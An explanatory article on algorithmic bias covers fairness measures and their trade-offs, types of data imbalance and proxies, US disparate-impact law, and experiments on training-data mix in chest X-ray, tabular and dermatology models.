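# Algorithmic bias in education, hiring, healthcare and law, and the part played by imbalanced data

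## What unequal treatment by an algorithm means and how it is measured

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of an automated system to work less well, or to produce worse outcomes, for some groups of people than for others. The term is used loosely. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026), an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, applies it to inaccurate results as well as prejudicial and unjust ones. The academic field dates from the 1990s. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems according to whether it came from existing institutions, technical constraints, or the circumstances in which people use a system. The public began to pay more attention in the 2010s, when journalists and researchers started testing systems that courts, employers and technology companies were already using.

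In many of these systems, a computer program derives a rule from past records and applies it to a new person, and an institution acts on the result. Employers use them to predict who will do well in a job, hospitals to predict who will fall ill, and universities to predict who will fail a course.

### From records to a decision

An imaginary employer wants software to sort job applicants. It gathers records of past employees to use as training data. Each record has features (years of experience, degree, postcode) and a label, which is the outcome the employer wrote down, such as whether the person did well in the first year.

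Training starts with an arbitrary rule. The software applies the rule to the records, compares its guesses with the labels, and adjusts the weight on each feature to reduce the total error. After many repetitions, the final rule is the model. For a new applicant, the model produces a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 representing the probability of the outcome.

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold. For example, an employer might interview everyone who scores above 0.5. A lower threshold lets in more people who would do badly, and a higher one turns away more people who would do well, so the choice depends on which mistake the employer considers worse.

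As Birhane notes, a training method that counts all errors alike can favour the majority. Suppose 950 of 1,000 records come from one group and 50 from another. One rule gets the whole large group right and half of the small group wrong, which gives 25 errors and 97.5% accuracy. Another rule gets the whole small group right but makes 30 errors in the large one, for 97% accuracy. Training favours the first rule because it makes fewer errors in total, even though it fails half the small group.

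### One set of applicants, several measures

Now the employer scores 200 new applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and the employer selects everyone with 0.8. Suppose the employer later learns how all 200 would have done in the job, although a real employer could not learn this about the people it rejected.

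| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected (score 0.8), would do well | 40 | 16 |
| Selected (score 0.8), would do badly | 10 | 4 |
| Rejected (score 0.2), would do well | 10 | 16 |
| Rejected (score 0.2), would do badly | 40 | 64 |

The usual measures all come from these eight numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group who would do well | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
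| Selection rate | share of the group selected | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate divided by the highest group's rate | 50/50 = 1.00 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | among those who would do badly, share selected | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 6% |
| False negative rate | among those who would do well, share rejected | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |
| True positive rate | among those who would do well, share selected | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
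| Calibration at 0.8 | among those scoring 0.8, share who would do well | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Calibration at 0.2 | among those scoring 0.2, share who would do well | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the two true positive rates, here 80% minus 50%, or 30 percentage points.

The scores are equally well calibrated for both groups, so a score of 0.8 means a four-in-five chance of doing well in either group. Yet a capable applicant from group B has a 50% chance of rejection, compared with 20% for a capable applicant from group A. The impact ratio is also low, as group B's selection rate is only 40% of group A's. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

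The employer could equalise the selection rates by picking 30 more people at random from group B's low scorers. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 50%, giving an impact ratio of 1. But on average only six of those 30 would do well. Group B's false positive rate would rise from 6% to 41%, about twice group A's, and 22 of its 50 selected applicants would succeed, compared with 40 of 50 in group A. During a dispute over risk scores for criminal defendants, researchers proved that an imperfect system cannot equalise all of these measures at once when base rates differ.

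Which error matters more depends on what happens when a score passes the threshold. A false positive in hiring benefits the applicant, while a false positive in police face matching makes an innocent person a suspect.

### Four things called imbalance

People who attribute a gap like group B's to "imbalanced data" may mean any of four problems, and a solution to one may not fix another.

The simplest fault in training data is underrepresentation, a shortage of examples from some group. Suppose a company trains dictation software on recordings of Londoners and sells it in Glasgow. The training transcripts are accurate, but too few of them contain Glaswegian speech for the model to learn from. More recordings from Glasgow should help. This fault gets the most attention, perhaps more than it deserves. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025)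 found it less harmful in their experiments than researchers usually assume.

Labels can also be wrong more often for one group than for another, a fault called label bias. Suppose 20 in every 100 people have diabetes in each of two groups, but the second group sees doctors less often, so clinics record 18 cases per 100 people in the first group and 10 in the second. A model that learned these labels perfectly would rate the second group as healthier. Label bias is worse than a shortage of data because it also distorts the measures used to check the model. Error rates and calibration compare the model's output with the labels, so a model that reproduces the clinics' mistakes will score well on them. Only the selection rate and impact ratio are unaffected, because they don't take the outcome into account. Collecting more records from the same clinics would not correct the problem, since the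 new records would contain the same errors.

Recorded base rates can also differ between groups. In Adult, a widely used dataset of American incomes, Ceccon and colleagues report that 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A model trained on it will tend to score women lower even if the data includes plenty of women and every income is correct. Such a gap may be real, or it may come from bad labels, as in the diabetes example. To find out which, someone has to check the records against an outside source, such as blood tests for diabetes.

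Finally, past decisions may have favoured one group. If a firm's managers preferred men for twenty years and the label is "was hired", the labels accurately record the managers' decisions, and a model trained on them learns the same preference. Using job performance as the label only partly helps, because the firm has no performance records for the women it turned away.

Real datasets often mix these faults. Bias can also arise without any fault in the data, through choices made in training and testing, such as the employer's threshold. Birhane points to such choices as further sources of bias and lists the slogan "bias in, bias out" among the field's myths.

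### Why deleting the column does not work

A common first idea is to remove race or sex from the records so the model cannot use it. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, describes it as the easiest check to make and the hardest to defend.

Deleting a protected attribute from the data leaves its proxies, which are features that reveal group membership without naming it. Some are informative on their own, such as a first name or a women's college on a résumé, or a postcode in a segregated city. Others reveal group membership only in combination. Suppose each feature predicts a person's sex correctly 60% of the time. If the features err independently, a majority vote over 25 of them is right about 85% of the time, and a vote over 101 is right about 98% of the time. Real features overlap, so it takes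 more of them, but a browsing history contains thousands. When the deleted attribute helped to predict the label, training tends to recover it from the remaining features because doing so lowers the error.

Ceccon and colleagues measure how much information about the protected attribute remains in the other features by training another model to predict the attribute from them. Their measure is the probability that this model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A result of 0.5 means that the features contain no information about group membership, and 1 means that they identify the group completely.

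Developers can remove the proxies as well, but they may lose relevant information. A postcode may also indicate the length of a commute, and in medicine sex itself can matter to the diagnosis. And without a record of who belongs to which group, nobody can compute the measures in the table above.

"Proxy" can also mean a measurable substitute for the outcome one cares about. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) gives the example of using health spending in place of health need. Such a substitute, called a proxy label, can produce label bias when it tracks the real outcome less accurately for one group than for another.

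### When a difference is an injustice

Ahmad and colleagues call a system biased if even one widely accepted measure shows any gap between groups. This standard is useful for flagging possible problems but poorly suited to judging whether a system is unjust, because nearly every imperfect system would count as biased, including the imaginary employer's, both before and after its attempted repair. Calling a gap unjust requires a further premise about what people are owed.

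*Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, sets out several possible accounts of unfair treatment. Fairness depends partly on which groups are treated differently. An employer that rejects left-handed applicants acts arbitrarily, but those applicants can find work elsewhere. If banks, landlords and schools also rejected left-handed people, handedness would determine a person's place in society, as race and sex have done. Gaps by race or sex carry more moral weight because they add to disadvantages people already face elsewhere.

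It also matters whether the criterion serves its purpose. If a warehouse demands a degree for lifting boxes, and the demand mostly excludes group B, the effect is much the same as excluding group B openly. An accounting job that needs an accounting qualification is harder to judge when group A holds the qualification more often. Here people part ways over what equality of opportunity requires:

- On a narrow view, the employer must treat people alike if they are similarly qualified today, and the gap wrongs nobody.
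- A middle view asks decision makers to discount differences that past injustice produced. A university would read an applicant's grades in the light of the school that gave them.
- A broad view puts the duty on society's basic institutions, which should give people of equal ability and ambition equal prospects from the start.

Each view has difficulties. The narrow view requires little more than consistency, since an employer may define "qualified" as "willing to accept low pay". The middle view has no obvious limit, and at the extreme it would require a bank to lend to someone who cannot repay. According to the economist John Roemer, the disagreement is about when the competition starts, meaning the age from which people are held responsible for how they compare with others.

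Judging Group B's 20% selection rate therefore requires knowing its cause. If the model was trained on too few people from Group B, or the labels undercounted their successes, then equally able applicants were treated differently, which is unfair even under the narrow view. If the difference in base rates is real and results from worse schools, the selection rate is unfair only under the middle and broad views. The employer would pay to correct it under the middle view, and taxpayers would under the broad view.

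Some complaints need no comparison between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that someone fared worse than others from the complaint that they did not get the treatment they were due. A man jailed because of a false match has the second complaint even if the software errs equally often for everyone. Treatment can also become more equal by getting worse for one group. The employer could close its 30-point equal opportunity gap by rejecting another 15 capable applicants from group A, which would help no one in group B.

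### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, including through deliberate use of a proxy. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the employer may respond that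 the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

The disparate-impact and disparate-treatment doctrines can conflict. New Haven's fire department threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best, for fear of a disparate-impact suit, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that throwing it out was itself disparate treatment. An employer that picked 30 extra people because they belonged to group B would run a similar risk. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, goes further. It concludes that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute, and that disparate-impact liability should reach only practices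 that make intentional discrimination a significant likelihood. The opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims remain available, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The federal Education Department has dropped disparate impact from its own enforcement in schools. It now treats a policy that disproportionately harms one group of students as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

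## Experiments that change the make-up of the training data

Underrepresentation is the easiest fault in training data to study, because researchers can create it on purpose. They train one model on a full dataset and another on the same dataset with part of one group removed, then test both on the same people. If the group fares worse with the second model, the missing examples are the reason. Such experiments on X-rays, census records and loan files have found anything from clear harm to no effect. Arithmetic explains part of this variation, as a small invented example shows.

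### One cut-off for two groups

An employer gives applicants a test on which both groups' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Everyone in group A who scores above 50 would do well in the job, but in group B a score above 40 is enough, perhaps because the test relies on vocabulary that group A is more likely to know. The right cut-off is therefore 50 for group A and 40 for group B. But the model is given only the score, so it must use the same cut-off for everyone.

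Suppose the training data contains 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, with nine people from A and one from B at each point on the scale. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 49 would admit one more capable person from B, but also nine people from A who would do badly. Training therefore leaves the cut-off at 50, which produces only 10 errors in 1,000. All ten are capable people from group B, so the rule rejects one in six of that group's 60 capable members while making no mistakes about group A.

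With 500 people from each group, there are five people from A and five from B at each point on the scale. Lowering the cut-off by a point now corrects five errors in B and creates five in A, so the total is 50 errors for any cut-off between 40 and 50.

| Cut-off | Errors with 900 A and 100 B | Errors with 500 A and 500 B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 in A, 10 in B | 0 in A, 50 in B |
| 45 | 45 in A, 5 in B | 25 in A, 25 in B |
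| 40 | 90 in A, 0 in B | 50 in A, 0 in B |

Balancing the data can shift error from one group to the other, but it doesn't remove any. It doesn't guarantee an even split, since cut-offs of 45 and 50 give the same total error on the balanced data. If real applicants from A still outnumber those from B nine to one, a cut-off of 45 produces 50 errors per 1,000 applicants, compared with 10 at the old cut-off of 50. Collecting more records in the original proportions would not help, because with 9,000 people from A and 1,000 from B the best single cut-off is still 50. Removing the error completely requires a cut-off of 50 for A and 40 for B, which the model can apply only if it has a feature that reveals the group. An employer that did this openly would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

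### What a small sample costs

A model allowed a separate cut-off for each group must still estimate both from the data. With 100 records from group B, the scores lie about a point apart, and the data only places the cut-off between the highest-scoring failure and the lowest-scoring success. The midpoint between those two scores misses the true cut-off by about half a point on average. With 900 records from group A, the average miss is about a twentieth of a point. Unlike the conflict over a shared cut-off, this disadvantage shrinks as group B's records accumulate, even if group A's grow just as fast.

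Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law for how a group's error depends on the number of training examples:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

- The term $\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p}$ is the part of the error that only the group's own examples reduce. Here $n_g$ is the number of examples from group $g$, $\sigma_g$ sets the size of this part, and $p$ sets how fast it falls. If $p$ is 0.5, four times as many examples halve it.
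- The term $\tau_g^2\, n^{-q}$ is the part that anyone's examples reduce, where $n$ is the size of the whole training set, and $\tau_g$ and $q$ play the same roles as $\sigma_g$ and $p$.
- The constant $\delta_g$ is the error that remains however many examples the developers collect.

If developers train a separate model for each group, $\tau_g$ is zero, because data from other groups doesn't affect the group's model. If group membership has no bearing on the prediction, $\sigma_g$ is zero, and leaving a group out of the training data reduces accuracy for that group only by making the dataset smaller. Many cases lie in between, such as a linear model in which two groups share every weight but have different baselines. Data from both groups then helps to estimate the weights, but only a group's own data helps to estimate its baseline.

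Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets and got very different values. In a task that involved sorting photographs of things that travel by air from things that travel by land, the fitted values imply that ten times as many animal photographs would cut the own-group part of the error for animals by about two-thirds. In the Adult income data, ten times as many women would cut that part of the error for women by about 4%. These estimates are rough because a range of values fits the same results. When the researchers used fits from ten small pilot samples of book reviews to choose the best mix for a training set of 40,000, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

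The law implies that giving a minority more than its population share of the training data can improve accuracy over the whole population. Each added example from a group helps less than the one before, so a minority's early examples reduce error more than the majority's late ones. If the groups have the same $\sigma_g$ and $p$ is 1, error over the whole population is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to the square root of its population share. A group that makes up 10% of the population should then supply 25% of the training data. But the law leaves out the effect of the shared cut-off. According to the law, more examples from group A can never make things worse for group B, but in the employer's test they do.

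### Chest X-rays with more or fewer women

Much of the experimental evidence that underrepresentation does harm comes from medical imaging. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect chest diseases on sets of X-rays that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. They used two public collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images of 30,805 patients) and CheXpert (224,316 images of 65,240 patients). They tested three network designs and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

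The training sets within a collection were all the same size (48,568 images for NIH), so adding images of women meant removing images of men. The male and female images contained equal numbers of cases of each disease, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the results. The measure was the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the network ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it.

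Networks trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC across the diseases was significantly lower than with an even split. Moving to an even split did not significantly reduce performance on the sex that had been in the majority. A network trained equally on men and women performed about as well on men's X-rays as one trained only on men, despite having half as many images of men. One would expect this with tens of thousands of images, since each additional image tends to improve performance less.

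The drop that Larrazabal and colleagues found was statistically significant, but Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) describe it as not large in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*. They found only slight effects when they tried 11 mixes of men and women in COVID-19 detection. Their test may have been too easy to reveal larger effects. The COVID-19 images came from one collection and the other images from another, so a network could have told them apart by signs of their source, which are unrelated to sex.

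A more serious problem with the X-ray collections is that a few people can dominate the training, since NIH includes up to 184 images of a single patient. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with one image per patient. The share of women still affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain the whole gap. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, networks performed better on men's X-rays than on women's in the NIH collection, even after training only on women. In CheXpert the difference was reversed.

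If anatomy were the main cause, the same disease should produce the same gap in both collections. Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image to test whether breast tissue was obscuring the lungs, but this did not close the gap. They then took pneumothorax networks trained on each collection and tested them on images from the other. A large gap appeared only on the NIH test images, regardless of which collection the network had trained on. Some of the gap may therefore come from those images or their labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and changing the mix of patients in the training data would not fix that.

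Using equal numbers of women and men does not guarantee equal results either. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) used brain scans from equal numbers of women and men with matching ages. Their network detected the disease with a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men. The sexes scored similarly on most clinical measures of severity, so the gap does not seem to be due to the women being sicker.

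Even when a training set has equal numbers of women and men, disease can be more common in one sex. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, trained networks to detect narrowed leg arteries from scans of the calf. Every training set had as many women as men and as many healthy people as sick ones, but in the most extreme version all the sick people were men. When the researchers tested that network on a group in which both sexes had the same disease rate, its AUC was 0.21 lower than on a test set as skewed as its training data. The network had apparently used signs of sex to predict disease. The study had only 147 participants, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Larrazabal and colleagues had prevented this shortcut by equalising the cases.

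Other recent work mostly agrees that the mix of sexes matters, though the size of the effect varies. For knee ultrasound, *Evaluating the impact of sex bias on AI models in musculoskeletal ultrasound* reports worse results from male-only training than from female-only or balanced training. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, on brain scans, found a small rise in error that grew as the ratio of men to women went from 4:1 to 10:1. The largest gain appears in *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*, where training on equal numbers of men and women raised the best model's AUC for women from 0.83 to 0.90. The researchers also matched the men to the women by aneurysm diameter, which may explain why the AUC for men rose slightly too.

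### Removing people compared with mislabelling them

None of these studies shows whether underrepresentation is worse than other faults in the data. Ceccon and colleagues introduced underrepresentation and label bias into the same seven datasets, five tabular and two of medical images. To create underrepresentation, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative, so that a woman who earned more than $50,000, for example, was labelled as earning less. They left the test data unchanged and averaged the results of ten runs.

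The table gives the equal opportunity gap, where 0.17 means 17 percentage points. The tabular results are for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. The last column gives the measure, from 0.5 to 1, of how well the other features reveal the group.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
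|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| German (credit), people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images), dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
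| Crime (local crime rates), non-white group | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Removing the group entirely widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, women in Adult and women in the X-rays. Even in Adult, the gap was still 0.09 after four-fifths of the women were removed, and it rose to 0.21 only when the last fifth were removed too. Rolf and colleagues counted 10,771 women in their training data, and a fifth of that is more than 2,000, which is plenty for a logistic regression.

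The gap for unmarried people narrowed when they were left out of the training data, probably because of differing base rates. In the Adult dataset, 45% of married people earn more than $50,000, compared with 7% of unmarried people. A model trained only on married people predicts high incomes more often, so it identifies more of the unmarried high earners.

On the X-rays, flipping the labels of a fifth of the women with disease widened the gap more than leaving out every woman. In Adult, the two changes had the same effect. A fifth is not an extreme rate of mislabelling, since the clinics in the earlier diabetes example missed half the cases in the group that saw doctors less often.

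### Why proxies make bad labels worse

The harm from flipped labels depended heavily on how strong the proxies were. In COMPAS and Folktables, where the features predict race only weakly, even flipping every positive label did not widen the gap significantly. In the four comparisons with the strongest proxies, the gap reached 0.48 or more.

Suppose that, in the employer's test, managers wrongly recorded as failures the 20 people from group B who scored between 40 and 60 and did well. In the records, group B's cut-off then appears to be 60. If a proxy reveals the group, the model learns a cut-off of 50 for A and 60 for B, and it rejects 20 capable people from group B. If nothing reveals the group, the 900 correct records from A outweigh the 100 from B, the single cut-off stays at 50, and the model rejects only ten capable people. So a proxy that would protect group B from a badly placed shared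 cut-off also lets the model learn the managers' mistakes about group B alone.

Even when proxies are weak, bad labels can harm everyone. Flipping every positive label in COMPAS cut the share of non-reoffending Black defendants whom the model correctly identified from 68% to 7%, and the equivalent share for white defendants from 85% to 22%. The gap between the groups narrowed slightly, to 15 percentage points, but only because the model had become nearly useless for both.

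Experiments on other medical images support this account. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) relabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative in eleven combinations of dataset and group. Accuracy fell significantly only where a network could identify the group with a score above 0.9 on the scale in the table's last column, as with sex in chest X-rays (0.98 or more). Sex in photographs of the retina scores only 0.64, and there accuracy for the mislabelled group was mostly preserved because the network applied the correct rule it had learned from the other group.

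Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, used a network to classify mammograms by breast density. They mislabelled 30% of the patients in one borderline density category. When the errors were in images from Fujifilm machines, whose images a network can identify perfectly, the true positive rate for those images fell from 0.92 to 0.75 and barely changed for other makes. When the errors were in a random third of the images, the rates hardly changed for any group, as long as the researchers chose the threshold using correct labels.

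That condition matters because developers usually choose a threshold on data from the same source as the training data. Stanley and colleagues also mislabelled images from Hologic machines, which made up 89% of the collection. The true positive rate for Hologic images was 0.90 when the threshold was based on correct labels and 0.52 when it was based on the faulty ones. Makes of scanner stand in for groups of people in this experiment, but the threshold would be calculated in the same way for actual groups.

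As Ceccon and colleagues removed the features that best predicted sex from the Adult dataset, flipped labels had less effect on the gap, as would be expected if strong proxies make label bias worse. Group information is harder to remove from images because no single column holds it. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that traces outlines in images, found that suppressing group information inside the network did no better than ordinary training and could worsen results for the group that had been doing well.

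Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that adding badly labelled members of a group can leave the group worse off than omitting it. In the employer's test, for example, a model trained on group A alone uses a cutoff of 50 and rejects 10 capable people from B, while one also trained on B's faulty records rejects 20. The experimental evidence is weaker. With a fifth of the positive labels flipped, omitting the group gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in most of them the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. The clearest case was unmarried people in the Adult dataset, whose removal had narrowed the gap even when the labels were correct. The harm is possible, but these results do not show that it is common.

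### Why X-rays and census records give different answers

Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that designers of medical datasets should put diversity first, while Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overrates the importance of underrepresentation. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both teams used the NIH X-rays and found that leaving women out of the training data did harm. The null results come mainly from tabular datasets.

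Tabular data already reduces each person to a limited set of facts, and a relationship such as the one between education and income may be similar enough across groups for a model to learn it from the majority's records. An image network has to learn from the pixels what a diseased lung looks like, and male and female chests look different. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop to this difference in the images.

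The measures differ too. A group's AUC depends only on how the network ranks people within that group. If a network scored every woman 0.1 too low, its AUC for women would not change, but at a fixed threshold it would miss more of the women who were ill, and the equal opportunity gap would grow. Conversely, more false alarms can lower the AUC without changing the true positive rate. Ceccon and colleagues also let the training set shrink when they removed a group, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues replaced the removed images with others. The null results on tabular data are more striking as a result, because those models lost the group's examples and had fewer examples overall.

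Each study has limits that the other does not fix. Larrazabal and colleagues varied only sex, in two collections labelled by software. Ceccon and colleagues added no bias to their test data, but any errors in the original labels remained. They compared two groups at a time, mostly in datasets so large that even a fraction of a group was many people. They warn against using their result to justify no longer including disadvantaged groups, and suggest using scarce, well-labelled records for testing first.

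In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested when a group's share of the training data affects how well a model performs on that group. They took models trained on a random sample and continued the training on 11 sets of equal size, in which the group's share rose from 0% to 100%. In one collection of chest X-rays, the model did as well on older patients when the further training included none of them as when it included only them. In skin images, leaving out one source of photographs made the model almost 10% less accurate on that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original sample nor poor initial performance on the group predicted whether it would benefit from a larger share.

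The best predictor was how differently the model internally represented people from the two groups who had the same outcome. A network converts each image into a list of numbers before making its decision. If the numbers for sick people are similar in both groups, and so are the numbers for healthy people, a rule learned from one group also works for the other. Alloula and colleagues measured the difference between groups on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). They proved that when only the mix of groups changes and the internal representation stays fixed, a group's accuracy can shift by at most twice this difference plus the change in overall accuracy.

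The employer's test fits this account. Scores in the two groups have the same distribution overall, but among people who would do well, group B's scores start at 40 and group A's at 50, which gives a distance of 0.17. The account also distinguishes whether a model can identify a group from whether the group needs a different rule. Jones and Glocker found that a network could tell patients under 60 from older ones with a score of 0.93, in the same X-ray collection where leaving out older patients did no harm. Age was visible in the images, but the signs of disease were evidently similar enough at any age for one rule to work.

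Alloula and colleagues measured mostly modest effects, partly because their models had already been trained on a random mix of people. When they trained from scratch or retrained the whole network, the effects were up to ten times as large. This may help to explain why Larrazabal and colleagues found a clearer penalty, since their networks had not been trained on any X-rays before the experiment. In two large radiology models already trained on more than a million images, balancing further training by sex or race changed little, while balancing by the type or angle of scan raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. The groups in these tests were broad, however, so the share of non-white patients may still matter for one ethnic group even if it makes no difference to non-white patients as a whole.

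## Diagnosing skin disease across skin colour, sex and age

To build a network that diagnoses skin disease, developers usually start with one trained to sort everyday photographs, which already responds to edges, colours and textures. They then train it further on pictures of skin, each labelled with a diagnosis or simply as benign or malignant (cancerous). Some of these pictures are ordinary photographs, and others are dermoscopic images, which a doctor takes through a lit magnifying lens.

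Some diseases look different on dark skin. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lyme disease, whose rash is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on darker skin. Eczema also tends to be red on light skin and purple on dark. A network trained on eczema in mostly light-skinned patients can learn to rely on redness and so miss the purple form. Alloula and colleagues would expect a group's share of the training data to matter in this situation, because images of the same disease differ between groups.

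### Skin types in the public image collections

Researchers usually record skin colour as one of six Fitzpatrick types, from I (burns most easily) to VI (burns least easily). The scale describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and the review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that it was not designed as a general measure of skin colour.

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, combined 29 public collections totalling 1,135,082 images. Skin types II and III make up 78.9% of the images. Types V and VI make up only 5.8%, but an estimated 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide have these skin types. Children make up 3.0% of the images and 31.2% of patients. The skin type figures for the images are mostly estimates, because fewer than 3% of the images came with a recorded type and the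 researchers trained a model to fill in the rest.

Although 5.8% of the total is about 66,000 images, the share of known diagnoses that the collections cover on skin types V and VI has stayed close to zero. Meanwhile, the collections keep adding pictures of new diseases on light skin. Developers also often leave skin type out of their results. *Systematic review of deep learning image analyses* found that only 12 of 64 studies of skin-diagnosis software reported patients' ethnicity or skin type.

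### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

Before 2022, no public test collection contained biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled one from 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. For each lesion on dark skin (type V or VI), they looked for one on light skin (type I or II) with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. When they found no exact match, they used a lesion with a similar diagnosis, which kept the number of cancers almost equal, at 49 on light skin and 48 on dark.

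They tested three networks. ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients, and DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on images of mostly white patients. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs, and the table gives their majority verdict. The column for common diseases leaves out those that affect fewer than about 1 in 10,000 people.

| Network and skin type | AUC | Cancers detected | Benign lesions flagged | AUC, common diseases | AUC after fine-tuning |
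|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm, I–II | 0.64 | 41% | 25% | 0.68 | – |
| ModelDerm, V–VI | 0.55 | 12% | 11% | 0.70 | – |
| DeepDerm, I–II | 0.61 | 69% | 62% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| DeepDerm, V–VI | 0.50 | 23% | 32% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000, I–II | 0.72 | 2% | 1% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000, V–VI | 0.57 | 6% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Dermatologists, I–II | 0.75 | 84% | 40% | 0.80 | – |
| Dermatologists, V–VI | 0.62 | 40% | 21% | 0.81 | – |

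The networks had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test data, so all of them did much worse on these photographs, and worst on dark skin. DeepDerm detected 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin. It also flagged fewer benign lesions on dark skin, so its scores there were lower whether or not the patient had cancer. A lower threshold for dark skin would not have made it useful, because its AUC there was 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

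The two groups also differed in the types of cancer they contained. Common types such as melanoma made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin, and the networks had trained mainly on common types. When the researchers left out the rare diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was no longer lower on dark skin. The other two networks still had gaps, but these are very uncertain because only 16 cancers on dark skin remained. The clearest remaining difference was in DeepDerm, which detected 30 of the 42 common cancers on light skin and 5 of the 16 on dark skin.

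Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 by continuing their training on about 390 new photographs, 60% of the collection. They tested both models on images they had held back. Averaged over 20 random splits, the gap between light and dark skin disappeared, and DeepDerm improved on light skin too.

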